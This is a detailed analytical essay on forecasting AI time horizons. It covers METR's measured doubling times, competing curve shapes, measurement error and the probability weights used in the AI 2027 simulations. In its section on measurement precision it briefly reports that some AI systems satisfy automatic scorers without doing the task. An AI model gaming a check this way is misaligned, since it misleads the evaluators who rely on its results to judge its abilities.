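Much of Lifland's confidence comes from a different argument, about skills. An AI has to learn many unrelated things to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, but going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks mostly requires getting a little better at planning, noticing mistakes and correcting them. Lifland calls these skills long-horizon agency. They are useful in many kinds of tasks and at many points within a single task, so a small improvement could extend the horizon a long way. He admits he has had trouble making this argument rigorous.

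One way to make it more precise is to count skills. Suppose 100 new skills start to matter in the first doubling, 90 in the next, 81 in the one after that, and so on. The total approaches 1,000, and an AI that has learned them all can handle tasks of any length. The compute needed for each doubling is the number of new skills multiplied by the compute needed to learn each one, so

*r* = (ratio of new skills) × (ratio of compute per skill).

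If the compute per skill stays constant, *r* is 0.9. If it rises by 11% with each doubling, the rise cancels out the drop in the number of new skills to learn, and growth is exponential. If it rises by 20%, *r* is 1.08 and growth is subexponential.

The same intuition underlies the AI 2027 estimate that going from one week to one year might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. That estimate fits an *r* of 0.9, since titotal's rough count of six doublings per jump gives 0.9⁶, which is 0.53, or about half. titotal also writes that the model makes the step from one-month to two-month tasks 60% easier than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, but the formula makes it about 60% as hard, or 40% easier. The six-doubling calculation shows that 0.9 matches the forecasters' intuition reasonably well, but it is not evidence that the intuition is correct.

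titotal doubts the intuition for people and doubts it even more for language models. An amateur might manage a one-week job by following tutorials and copying code, whereas a one-year job calls for someone with years of experience. There are also far more examples and tutorials for short tasks, and language models depend on huge amounts of training data. In terms of the formula, titotal's point about data is that the compute needed per skill rises.

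Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, was also sceptical in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that people have "meta-skills" that let them do projects of any length. Lifland replied that he found the alternative extremely unintuitive. He added that one version of his model could stay exponential up to a point and then turn superexponential, but he thought this was fairly ad hoc and might drop it. Yet the skills argument seems to require a curve like this, because the difference between one-hour and four-hour tasks may still be mostly knowledge.

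Human experience may also be a poor guide to how well an AI's abilities carry over from short tasks to long ones. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* illustrates this with job trials. Employers use week-long trials to choose people for jobs that last years, because people who do well in the trial tend to do well in the job. AI systems can already pass many such trials but can do far fewer of the jobs. METR's day-long tasks look more like trials than like an ordinary day's work.

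The post is more favourable to the idea of chaining tasks together. An AI that could do any week of real work could, it seems, do a year's work by completing 50 such weeks in a row. How well this works depends on whether the AI can recognise its own failures. Suppose each attempt at a week's work has an 80% chance of being right, and the project needs every week to be right. Without checking, the AI's chance of completing the year is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. If it notices every failure and can try each week's work up to four times, the chance is 92%. If it notices only half of its failures, the chance is about 0.3% even with unlimited retries.

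*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, looks at software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The AI writes a set of tests for a large program and keeps revising the program until it passes them, so an occasional bad decision does little lasting damage. The post tentatively estimates that the 50% horizon on such tasks in March 2026 was between one month and several years, about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. It concludes that progress on them is already well into the superexponential range, since an AI that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes can work on tasks of any length.

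This is the most concrete support for the skills argument, but an exponential that started earlier could also have reached a horizon 20 times as long, which is about 4.3 doublings ahead. The estimate is also one person's judgement from a small set of demonstrations, including the author's own trials, a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself, some cybersecurity results, and findings that METR and Epoch AI had yet to publish. In the author's trials, the AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. On a research task that required improving something already well optimised, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mainly because it was bad at finding and choosing ideas. Redwood Research's post also finds that taste and judgement are improving much more slowly than general ability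 to work as an agent. The argument for easier doublings is therefore much stronger for work that an AI can check with little effort than for research as a whole.

### Why doublings might stay equally hard

An exponential also has theoretical arguments in its favour. Hilton describes a model from Toby Ord in which a long task is a chain of short subtasks, all equally difficult, and failing any of them ruins the whole task. If the AI makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

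*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the 50% horizon. To double *h*, developers must halve the rate of fatal mistakes. If each halving takes the same number of OOMs, *r* is 1. Error recovery fits into the model as a way to make fewer mistakes fatal. Catching half of the remaining fatal mistakes doubles the horizon, but any rate above zero still leaves it finite.

Hilton proposes an alternative in which a task is as hard as its hardest subtask. Longer tasks have more subtasks, so they are more likely to include a very hard one. Suppose the difficulty of each subtask is a random number. A task of length *t* gets *t* draws and an AI with horizon *h* gets *h* draws, and the AI succeeds if it holds the highest number. All the draws are equally likely to be the highest, so

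*p* = *h* / (*h* + *t*).

This is the same S-shaped curve that METR fits. Its slope is 0.69 per doubling, close to METR's average of 0.6. In this model, the logarithm of the horizon behaves like a chess rating. If AI's rating rises by the same amount with each OOM, the horizon grows exponentially, even after AI passes the human level.

The steady fall in mistakes or rise in rating is an assumption, so neither model proves that *r* is 1. But the models do show that fitting METR's success curves doesn't require an infinite horizon.

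### The case for harder doublings

Each doubling of task length halves the number of complete examples in a fixed amount of recorded human work, so the shortage of long examples gets worse. One recorded working year contains 12,000 ten-minute tasks, 250 eight-hour tasks or a single one-year task. The internet has plenty of finished programs but much less material showing how someone spent a year deciding what to build, abandoning bad plans and recovering from mistakes.

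Reinforcement learning could replace some of the missing examples, but feedback on long tasks is slow. An AI that works 30 times faster than a person would still take 12 days to attempt a one-year task, and over 33 years to attempt a thousand-year task. On the AI 2027 curve with an *r* of 0.9, the horizon goes from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks at the 2024 rate of progress. Developers couldn't train an AI on tasks of that length in that time, so the improvement would have to come entirely from skills learned on much shorter tasks.

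Longer tasks can require more training compute without making horizon growth subexponential. If each attempt takes twice as much compute when tasks get twice as long, training compute doubles with each doubling of the horizon. That is a constant 0.30 OOMs per doubling, so *r* is 1. If the AI also needs twice as many attempts, each doubling takes a constant 0.60 OOMs, and *r* is still 1. For *r* to rise above 1, the multiplier has to grow from one doubling to the next.

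The compute multiplier for each doubling can grow when a source of progress that needs little compute runs out. Suppose each doubling of the horizon requires a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which starts at one-thousandth of the compute used for initial training. The first doubling raises total training compute by less than 1%, or 0.004 OOMs. The next four take 0.04, 0.26, 0.74 and 0.96 OOMs. Doublings require little extra compute while reinforcement learning is a small part of the total, but the requirement then rises rapidly and settles at about one OOM per doubling. Growth then becomes exponential again, but much slower than before.

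These numbers are only an illustration, but Ord estimates that developers have already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold at little extra cost, which suggests that something similar could happen. titotal quotes a warning from METR's report that training AI to work as an agent may have given progress a one-time boost in 2024 and 2025. If so, the horizon would grow more slowly once the easy gains were gone.

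Long real-world projects are also messy. Kwa and colleagues list 16 factors that make tasks messier and AI performance worse, such as limited resources and mistakes that can't be undone. Irreversible mistakes especially undermine the test-and-retry method that works so well on easily checked software. If the new skills needed for year-long work are mainly judgement and taste, and these improve slowly, each doubling could take more effective compute than the last.

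Messiness affects *r* only if the tasks used to measure the horizon get messier as they get longer. If METR's long tasks are as tidy as its short ones, messiness instead raises the horizon an AI would need to replace real programmers.

Most of these difficulties would matter much less if skills transferred well. An AI that learned to plan and correct itself on day-long tasks might need few or no year-long examples. In its post, Redwood Research expects that developers generally can't run reinforcement learning at the scale at which they deploy AI, but that transfer from smaller tasks might not be hard. The strongest case for harder doublings therefore depends on poor transfer, and the contrast between work trials and jobs is suggestive evidence that transfer is poor. A stretch of harder doublings seems quite possible, particularly as reinforcement learning becomes a large part of training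 costs, but there is less reason to expect every doubling to be harder than the last indefinitely.

### An exponential with a lower threshold

A reader who corresponded with Kokotajlo on the AI Futures Project's blog thought an AI could reach superhuman ability with a finite time horizon. A software engineer who works for 40 years and spends a quarter of that time programming does ten years of programming. An AI that could reliably do ten-year tasks would therefore match anything one person could achieve. The reader suspected that even a one-month horizon at 80% reliability might be enough for a superhuman coder, and that the horizon could then keep growing exponentially to 100 years, 1,000 years and beyond.

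Kokotajlo still preferred a superexponential, but he called an exponential with a lower threshold for the Automated Coder a reasonable view. Users can represent that view in the AI Futures Model by setting *r* to 1 and lowering the required horizon. The table shows why these different assumptions can lead to the same forecast. It uses the AI 2027 starting values and leaves out any speed-up from AI research assistance.

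| Shape | Months to two working weeks | Months to ten working years |
|---|---|---|
| *r* of 0.9 | 26 | 37 |
| *r* of 1 | 37 | 73 |

A forecaster who combines an *r* of 0.9 with a ten-year threshold gets the same date as one who combines a plain exponential with a two-week threshold. The two may agree about what AI will be able to do on that date and disagree only about what horizon to assign to those abilities.

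This is possible because the Automated Coder is defined as an AI that can replace a company's coders, with no mention of time horizons. The threshold is an estimate of the METR time horizon such an AI would have. If the horizon rises steeply as AI approaches human ability at long projects, an AI barely able to replace the coders may already have a horizon of many years. If the horizon instead grows like a chess rating, the same AI might have a horizon of weeks or months.

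Forecasters should therefore choose the curve's shape and the threshold together. A straight line with a ten-year threshold makes sense only if one thinks that coding jobs require the ability to complete METR-style tasks of that length. Someone who chose ten years because they expected horizons to rise steeply near the human level, and then switched to a straight line (*r* = 1) without reconsidering the threshold, would add three years to the forecast without justification. A simulation that samples shape and threshold independently will include combinations that nobody believes. Lifland named the shape of the curve and the level needed to automate coding as the two biggest weaknesses of the time-horizon method.

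The two forecasters who agree on month 37 expect different 80% horizons after 24 months. The one with an *r* of 0.9 expects about 38 hours, and the one with the exponential expects about 10. Measurements at those lengths could distinguish the two forecasts more than a year before month 37.

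## What the data say about the shape of the curve

METR's measured time horizons have doubled faster in recent years than they did before 2024. How much faster depends on where the trend line starts. METR gave these doubling times when it enlarged its task suite in January 2026:

| Systems released from | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
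| 2024 | 89 days | 17x |

All three lines include the newest systems, so the three numbers are not independent evidence of a speed-up. METR also didn't retest pre-2023 systems on the new tasks, and the line that starts in 2019 combines its old estimates with its new ones.

A correction in March 2026 made the speed-up slightly smaller. METR's fitting procedure had penalised steep success curves by mistake. According to METR, the penalty tended to raise the 50% horizons of the strongest systems and lower those of the weakest, so progress looked faster than it was. The correction cut recent horizon estimates by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

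Newer figures put the doubling time a little above 89 days. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that METR's November 2026 update has horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The update also finds that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The next table counts that week as 40 hours and adds earlier horizons from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last column gives the average doubling time between each system and the one above it.

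| System | Release | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the system above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4.0 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.2 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | 4.0 months |

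Progress was slow between GPT-4 and o1 and has been faster since, but the doubling times don't shrink steadily down the column. They are also sensitive to error in the horizon estimates. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If its true horizon was 5 hours, the last two doubling times become 8.1 and 2.3 months, which looks like a dramatic acceleration. If it was 20 hours, they become 2.2 and 7.0 months, which looks like a slowdown.

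### Three explanations for the speed-up

One explanation is steady curvature, in which each doubling since 2019 has been a little quicker than the last and people noticed only once the effect had built up. An *r* below 1 produces this pattern on a calendar axis. If this explanation is right, doublings will keep getting shorter.

Alternatively, the slope may have changed once, in 2024, perhaps because developers began training models to reason and to work as agents. Horizons would then keep doubling every three or four months until something else changes.

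The speed-up could also be temporary. If it came from expanding reinforcement learning early on, while that was cheap, growth should fall back towards the old rate of one doubling about every seven months once that expansion ends.

The table shows what each explanation predicts, starting from a 40-hour horizon. In the first two rows, the next doubling takes 3.6 months. The last row applies if the boost has just ended.

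| Explanation | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady curvature (*r* of 0.9) | 133 hours | 576 hours | 55,000 hours |
| One change of slope | 127 hours | 403 hours | 4,100 hours |
| Temporary boost | 72 hours | 131 hours | 431 hours |

A year of good measurements should be enough to tell whether the boost has ended, because by then the predictions differ by a factor of three or more. Distinguishing steady curvature from a single change of slope takes much longer, because after a year those two predictions differ by a factor of only 1.4, less than the usual error in one of METR's horizon estimates.

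There is little sign so far that a boost is wearing off. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a forecast made when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. To allow for the possible speed-up, the author set the median at 24 hours and the 80th percentile at around 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and METR's November figure of a working week is already at about the forecast's 80th percentile.

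The older data fit a change of slope better than a smooth curve. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, added METR's earlier systems to an analysis of the recent ones and found a visible kink around mid-2024 that no single smooth curve fit well. This doesn't show whether the steeper slope after the kink will last.

### Curves that fit equally well

titotal fitted two curves to 11 of METR's data points. Both have three adjustable parameters and both grow faster than an exponential. One is the AI 2027 type of curve, with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 4.6 months, and each later doubling 8.4% shorter than the one before. The other is titotal's quadratic curve, which has no singularity.

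With titotal's parameters, the AI 2027 type of curve and the quadratic curve stay within about 15% of each other from 2019 to 2025. They first differ by a factor of two a year and a half after the data end. By 2030, the first has reached infinity and the second a few months. titotal concludes that 11 data points can't support even three parameters, let alone the nine or more in the full AI 2027 simulation.

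Moss's analysis is more thorough because it uses the individual task results instead of one horizon per system. It estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty together, then lets ability follow one of four curves over time. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic gives superexponential growth, a power law can bend either way, and an S-curve levels off.

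All four curves predict held-out results about equally well, but they give very different dates. These dates are averages for a 50% success rate. Moss uses 125 years as a high threshold because that value is associated with the AI Futures Model's Automated Coder.

| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
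| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never | – |

The spread between the first three curves grows from 10 months at the lower threshold to 31 months at the higher one. Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were correct, so none of them covers the uncertainty about the curve's shape. Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months on the exponential curve, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months.

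Moss also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, a date at which the horizon becomes infinite. The analysis starts with a range of plausible dates and narrows it if some dates fit the data better than others. The range hardly changed, so METR's results contain almost no information about when, or whether, the singularity occurs.

The power-law fit was superexponential, and Moss takes this as evidence against subexponential growth, at least among power-law curves. That limit is important because the S-curve fits just as well and eventually becomes subexponential.

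METR justifies its exponential by comparing it with a straight line and a hyperbola, using systems released between early 2019 and March 2025. The exponential fits much better than either. That is good evidence against growth by a fixed number of minutes a year and against very sharp curvature. It is much weaker evidence against the AI 2027 curve, because a plain hyperbola has an *r* of 0.5, and data that rule out 0.5 can still be compatible with AI 2027's 0.9.

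### Has growth already begun to level off?

The opposite possibility is that horizons follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then flattens. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to the 15 systems that METR counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max:

*h* = *γ* / (1 + e^(−(*δ*₁*d* + *δ*₂)))

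Here *d* is the release date, *γ* is the ceiling, and *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ set how steep the curve is and when it rises. The curve's estimated inflection point, where growth starts to slow, is 6 June 2025. METR had expected any inflection to be far in the future.

Ge and colleagues also built a model with two parts, because they think reasoning is a separate technology that arrived just as gains from larger models were running out:

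horizon = *γ*₁ × base ability × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning ability)

Base ability and reasoning each follow their own curve over time, and systems without reasoning are modeled with the base curve alone. If both curves are sigmoids, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026. The models were compared by mean squared error, the average squared gap between a curve and the horizons it was fitted to.

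| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Two parts, both sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two parts, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Two parts, both exponentials | 2,875 |

The single sigmoid seems to fit best by a wide margin, but the error measure favours it. Its fit minimised errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR's minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm. Suppose a curve predicts twice the true horizon for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. The two errors count equally on a logarithmic scale, but in minutes GPT-4's error is 4 and adds 16 to the sum of squares, while GPT-5's is 137 and adds almost 19,000. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few systems and provides very little evidence about whether growth was exponential over the preceding years.

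Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason. They also acknowledge that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their two-part model has more parameters than METR's. They say they aimed to offer a plausible alternative, and they accept that continued exponential growth is plausible too.

Measurements since then fit the single sigmoid poorly. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on the scale Ge and colleagues used, so the curve's ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. In December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR had already published an estimate of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, though with a wide margin of error. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and the best systems of autumn 2026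 are at around 40.

The two-part model predicted roughly the same horizons as METR's exponential until early July 2026, then a plateau. But in METR's November update, horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months and were well above the older exponential trend, which Ge and colleagues had considered too optimistic.

A later sigmoid could still fit, since a new breakthrough can always start another period of growth. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model in which several technologies, each following a sigmoid, multiply together. Growth is exponential until the earliest technology passes its inflection point, slows as each of the others passes its own, and stops after the last. In this simplified version, the doubling time gets longer between the first and last inflection points, whereas METR's got shorter. The model could produce a speed-up only if a newer technology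 improved faster than earlier ones, as reasoning may have done.

The left half of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so early data are a poor guide to its ceiling. METR warns that small differences in such data can produce wildly different ceilings. titotal found the same problem in the AI 2027 forecast's treatment of RE-Bench. A fit to the scores that left the ceiling free suggested that AI had almost reached its maximum. Lifland and Jurkovic had avoided this result by setting the ceiling at a guessed value of 2.0, a third above their estimate for the best human.

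### How precise the horizons are

Better measurements would help, but the longest horizons are the hardest to measure. METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for systems such as Claude Opus 4.5 that can do most of the tasks. For that system, the lower end of the interval was 1 hour 49 minutes, and a METR researcher did not know whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. For Opus 4.6, the upper end of the interval is 13 times the lower end, a difference of more than a year of progress at the current rate.

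To estimate a system's horizon, METR needs many tasks shorter than that horizon and many longer. The forum user shash42 counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that determined most horizons in 2025 (*How to game the METR plot*, 2025). Getting one or two more of them right could raise a system's horizon considerably. The January suite had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, which is why METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Lee points out that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could therefore be a statistical artifact.

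Cheating is another source of error. Some systems satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the task, and METR has to decide how to count those attempts. Depending on that decision, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270. The difference is 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. An error that large could hide any of the bends discussed here.

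Only new tasks can reduce the uncertainty substantially, because more attempts at the same tasks add little information. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in October 2026, checked how often an AI either succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on every one. If attempts were independent, this should have happened about 60% of the time, but it happened 83% of the time. The sixth attempt at a task therefore adds much less information than the first.

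The human times are also uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR used an expert's estimate because it had no valid human result. In the comments on Moss's post, a statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. METR relies on estimates most heavily for the longest tasks.

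Errors of this sort affect many systems at once. If METR overestimates the length of a task, every AI that can do it gets a longer horizon. The errors partly cancel in comparisons between two systems of similar ability, and METR notes that relative comparisons are somewhat more precise for this reason. But the errors make the shape of the trend harder to judge. If tasks longer than eight hours really take people half as long as METR thinks, correcting the estimates would shorten the newest systems' horizons by up to one doubling and barely change those of older systems. The mistake about human speed would therefore have bent the graph upward.

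The 80% horizon, which the AI 2027 model uses, depends heavily on how it is defined. Moss distinguishes a typical task of a given length from a random one. Some tasks are far harder than others that take people equally long, and these lower the average success rate. In the discussion of Moss's post, a METR researcher compared estimates for a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5. Its 80% horizon was about 110 minutes for typical tasks, 42 minutes by METR's method, and 5 minutes for random tasks.

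METR's researchers replied that their method is closer to the random-task definition, because each fitted curve includes both easy and hard tasks at every length. Moss withdrew the claim that METR measures the typical case but still doubted that METR's figure matched either definition. The statistician's model, which also used the random-task definition, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. So the 5-minute figure is probably too low, though errors in the estimated human times may explain part of the gap.

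This dispute changes the dates less than one might expect, because a uniform error moves the line down without changing its slope. On Moss's exponential curve, a one-month horizon at 80% reliability arrives in February 2029 for typical tasks and October 2030 for random ones, a delay of 20 months. On the quadratic curve, the delay is 11 months.

### A linear index beside an exponential horizon

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) offers a partial check, because it combines many benchmarks and doesn't depend on how long tasks take people. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in roughly a straight line since 2024, by about 14 or 15 points a year, which is about 90% faster than before April 2024. The slope therefore changed at about the same time as in METR's series.

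The scores and horizons of the same systems show that a straight line for one measure is consistent with an exponential for the other.

| System | ECI score | 50% time horizon | ECI points per horizon doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | 142.3 | 40 minutes | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 3 hours | 3.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | about 40 hours | 4.5 |

The index has risen by about 4.5 points with each doubling of the horizon. It therefore behaves like the logarithm of the horizon, so adding a fixed number of points multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles about every 3.9 months.

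The statistics behind such an index explain the pattern. In the model that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's tasks, the chance of success depends on the AI's ability *α* and the task's difficulty *θ*:

ln(odds of success) = *α* − *β* × *θ*

The chance of success is even when *θ* equals *α*/*β*. If every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, *s*, then raising *α* by *β* × *s* doubles the task length at which the chance is even. Steady growth in ability therefore produces exponential growth in the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found that their ability estimates, once rescaled, matched the logarithms of METR's horizons with an *R*² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match.

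Their ability scores don't depend on METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so that assumption alone is unlikely to explain the speed-up in METR's series. Their models also predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the different methods nearly agreed on the strongest systems. They treat the exponential trend as an observation about the data and don't dispute it.

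The same equation gives a more direct way to look for *r*. If each OOM of effective compute raises ability by the same amount, the number of OOMs needed to double the horizon is proportional to *s*, the difficulty added by doubling the task length. *r* is then the ratio of each value of *s* to the previous one. If longer tasks need fewer and fewer new skills, as Lifland argues, *s* should shrink as tasks get longer, and a graph of difficulty against the logarithm of human time should flatten.

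Nguyen and Fithian's line is close to straight apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. So there is no clear sign that doublings add less difficulty between 30 minutes and about a day, and an *r* close to 1 describes that range reasonably well. This is the most relevant test of the skills argument in METR's data, though it relies on poorly measured long tasks and assumes that ability rises evenly with compute. It also stops at about a day, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the line should stay straight beyond that. It could become flatter or steeper.

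No experiment can decide whether ability itself grows linearly. A score of 160 isn't twice as good as a score of 80, and another index could stretch the top of the scale and turn the straight line into a curve that bends upward. Human time is easier to interpret, but it is also only one of many possible scales. Anyone who claims that AI progress is accelerating needs to specify the measure as well as the axis.

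### Acceleration inside Anthropic

The strongest recent evidence of acceleration comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic's internal data, published on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. On the benchmark index Anthropic uses, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9x, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

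These results look more like a change of slope than steady curvature. In Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the scores follow a line that suddenly becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. The data include three internal models that were better than any public one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. If so, later models should have returned to the earlier rate. The internal models instead stayed on the steeper line, and adding the newest ones raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7x to 1.9x.

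Three models are still a very small sample, and outsiders can't check them. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Infobae also reports that METR warned that the index covers easily verified tasks, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Public data for the whole industry show much less acceleration. The best ECI score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to its earlier rate.

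Even if the doubling in speed is real, it isn't evidence that *r* is below 1 in the AI Futures Model. METR very tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and is confident that faster growth in compute doesn't explain it. In the model, AI research assistance makes effective compute grow faster but doesn't change *r*.

METR's longer record has the same ambiguity. If effective compute grew at a constant 1.43 OOMs a year, each doubling took 0.77 OOMs when the doubling time was 196 days and 0.35 OOMs when it was 89 days, which suggests that doublings became much easier. But if effective compute grew 2.2 times as fast in the later period, each doubling took the same number of OOMs in both periods. Estimates of software progress are far too imprecise to tell these cases apart.

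### Growth on real work

Time horizons may also follow a different curve on benchmarks than on the work companies want to automate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with OpenAI's published figures on its own use of AI for research. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle with 80% success grew far more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam concludes that the gap between benchmarks and reality is widening.

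Four months at one company can't establish a long-term growth rate, and staff may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. But METR's November results suggest something similar. Faisal reports that no system met the required standard on work that calls for judgement, though the best could complete a week's worth of tasks with checkable answers.

If the gap keeps widening, a forecaster can't convert real work into METR's units with a single fixed factor. Lifland treated six months of real work as equivalent to ten years on METR's scale, a factor of 20. Suppose the METR horizon doubles every four months and the real-work horizon every eight. The factor would double every eight months, rising from 20 to 160 in two years. The METR horizon needed to automate coding would then be three doublings longer, even if the METR trend had stayed exponential.

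## Giving probabilities to the three shapes

When the data can't settle which shape is right, a forecaster can give each one a probability. Lifland and Jurkovic did so in April 2025:

| Shape | *r* | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 0.9 | 45% | 40% |
| Exponential | 1 | 45% | 50% |
| Subexponential | 1.1 | 10% | 10% |

The forecasters thought doublings were more likely to get easier than harder because horizons had grown faster since 2024 and longer tasks seemed to need fewer new skills. They weren't sure the second reason applied to AI. They chose the percentages by judgement, not calculation.

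### How a simulation uses the weights

Each run of the simulation begins by choosing a shape at random. The computer draws a number between 0 and 1. With Lifland's weights, it could choose the superexponential curve if the number is below 0.45, the subexponential curve if it is between 0.45 and 0.55, and the exponential curve if it is higher. It then draws the other inputs, such as the first doubling time, the horizon threshold, and the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap enough.

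Suppose a run draws a first doubling time of 3.5 months, a threshold of 1,000 hours and 6 months for speed and cost. The threshold is 12 doublings above the 15-minute start. If the run is superexponential, the doublings take 25 months, and adding the 6 months gives a total of 31. The total is 48 months if the run is exponential and 81 if subexponential. The simulation then allows for AI speeding up research and for companies having better systems than they release, and records the date.

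After thousands of runs, about 45% of the recorded dates come from superexponential runs, 45% from exponential ones and 10% from subexponential ones. The forecast is a mixture of three distributions. If *F*ₛ(*t*), *F*ₑ(*t*) and *F*ᵤ(*t*) are the chances of reaching the milestone by time *t* under the superexponential, exponential and subexponential shapes, the overall chance is

*F*(*t*) = 0.45 × *F*ₛ(*t*) + 0.45 × *F*ₑ(*t*) + 0.10 × *F*ᵤ(*t*).

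### What ten percentage points can do

The simplest mixture has only one date for each shape. With the AI 2027 starting values, a one-month horizon arrives after 28, 42 or 65 months. The mean of the mixture is

0.45 × 28 + 0.45 × 42 + 0.10 × 65 = 38 months.

By month 28, 45% of the probability has arrived, and by month 42 the total is 90%, so the median is 42 months.

If ten points move from exponential to superexponential, the total probability by month 28 becomes 55%, so the median falls to 28 months. The mean falls only to 36.6 months. Any shift of more than five points would have had the same effect on the median, and probably no one can judge these probabilities to within five points.

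The actual simulation doesn't jump like this, because it also draws the first doubling time from a range. All three dates are proportional to that doubling time, so if it is 20% longer, the run takes 20% longer to reach the horizon. Each date becomes a spread, and the spreads overlap. The table uses lognormal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic axis, centred on the same 28, 42 and 65 months. The last row has the same relative spread as Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% range for the doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months.

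| Top of the 80% range divided by the bottom | Median with weights 45/45/10 | Median with weights 55/35/10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no spread) | 42 months | 28 months | 14 months |
| 1.3 | 37 months | 32 months | 5 months |
| 3.6 | 36.3 months | 34.7 months | 1.6 months |

Without spread, no run arrives between months 28 and 42, so the median jumps across the gap. With a wide spread, many runs of every shape arrive in those months, so the median moves gradually. The chance of arrival by month 30 also changes little, from 37% to 40%.

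Larger disagreements about the weights still matter, especially for a high threshold. If the superexponential weight falls to 20%, with the subexponential weight still at 10%, the median for a one-month horizon is 40 months. If it rises to 60%, the median is 34 months. For Lifland's threshold of ten working years, the corresponding medians are 69 and 50 months. Small errors in the weights therefore change the forecast fairly little, but someone who thinks superexponential growth is unlikely will get a noticeably later date.

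### Three values of *r* or a continuous range

Giving "superexponential" one weight treats it as a single curve. It was a single curve in the original AI 2027 model, because *r* was exactly 0.9 in every superexponential run. If *r* could be anything from 0.85 to 0.95, the one-month horizon would arrive after 23 to 34 months. That 11-month range is almost as wide as the gap between the model's superexponential and exponential dates. A ten-year horizon would arrive after 28 to 51 months.

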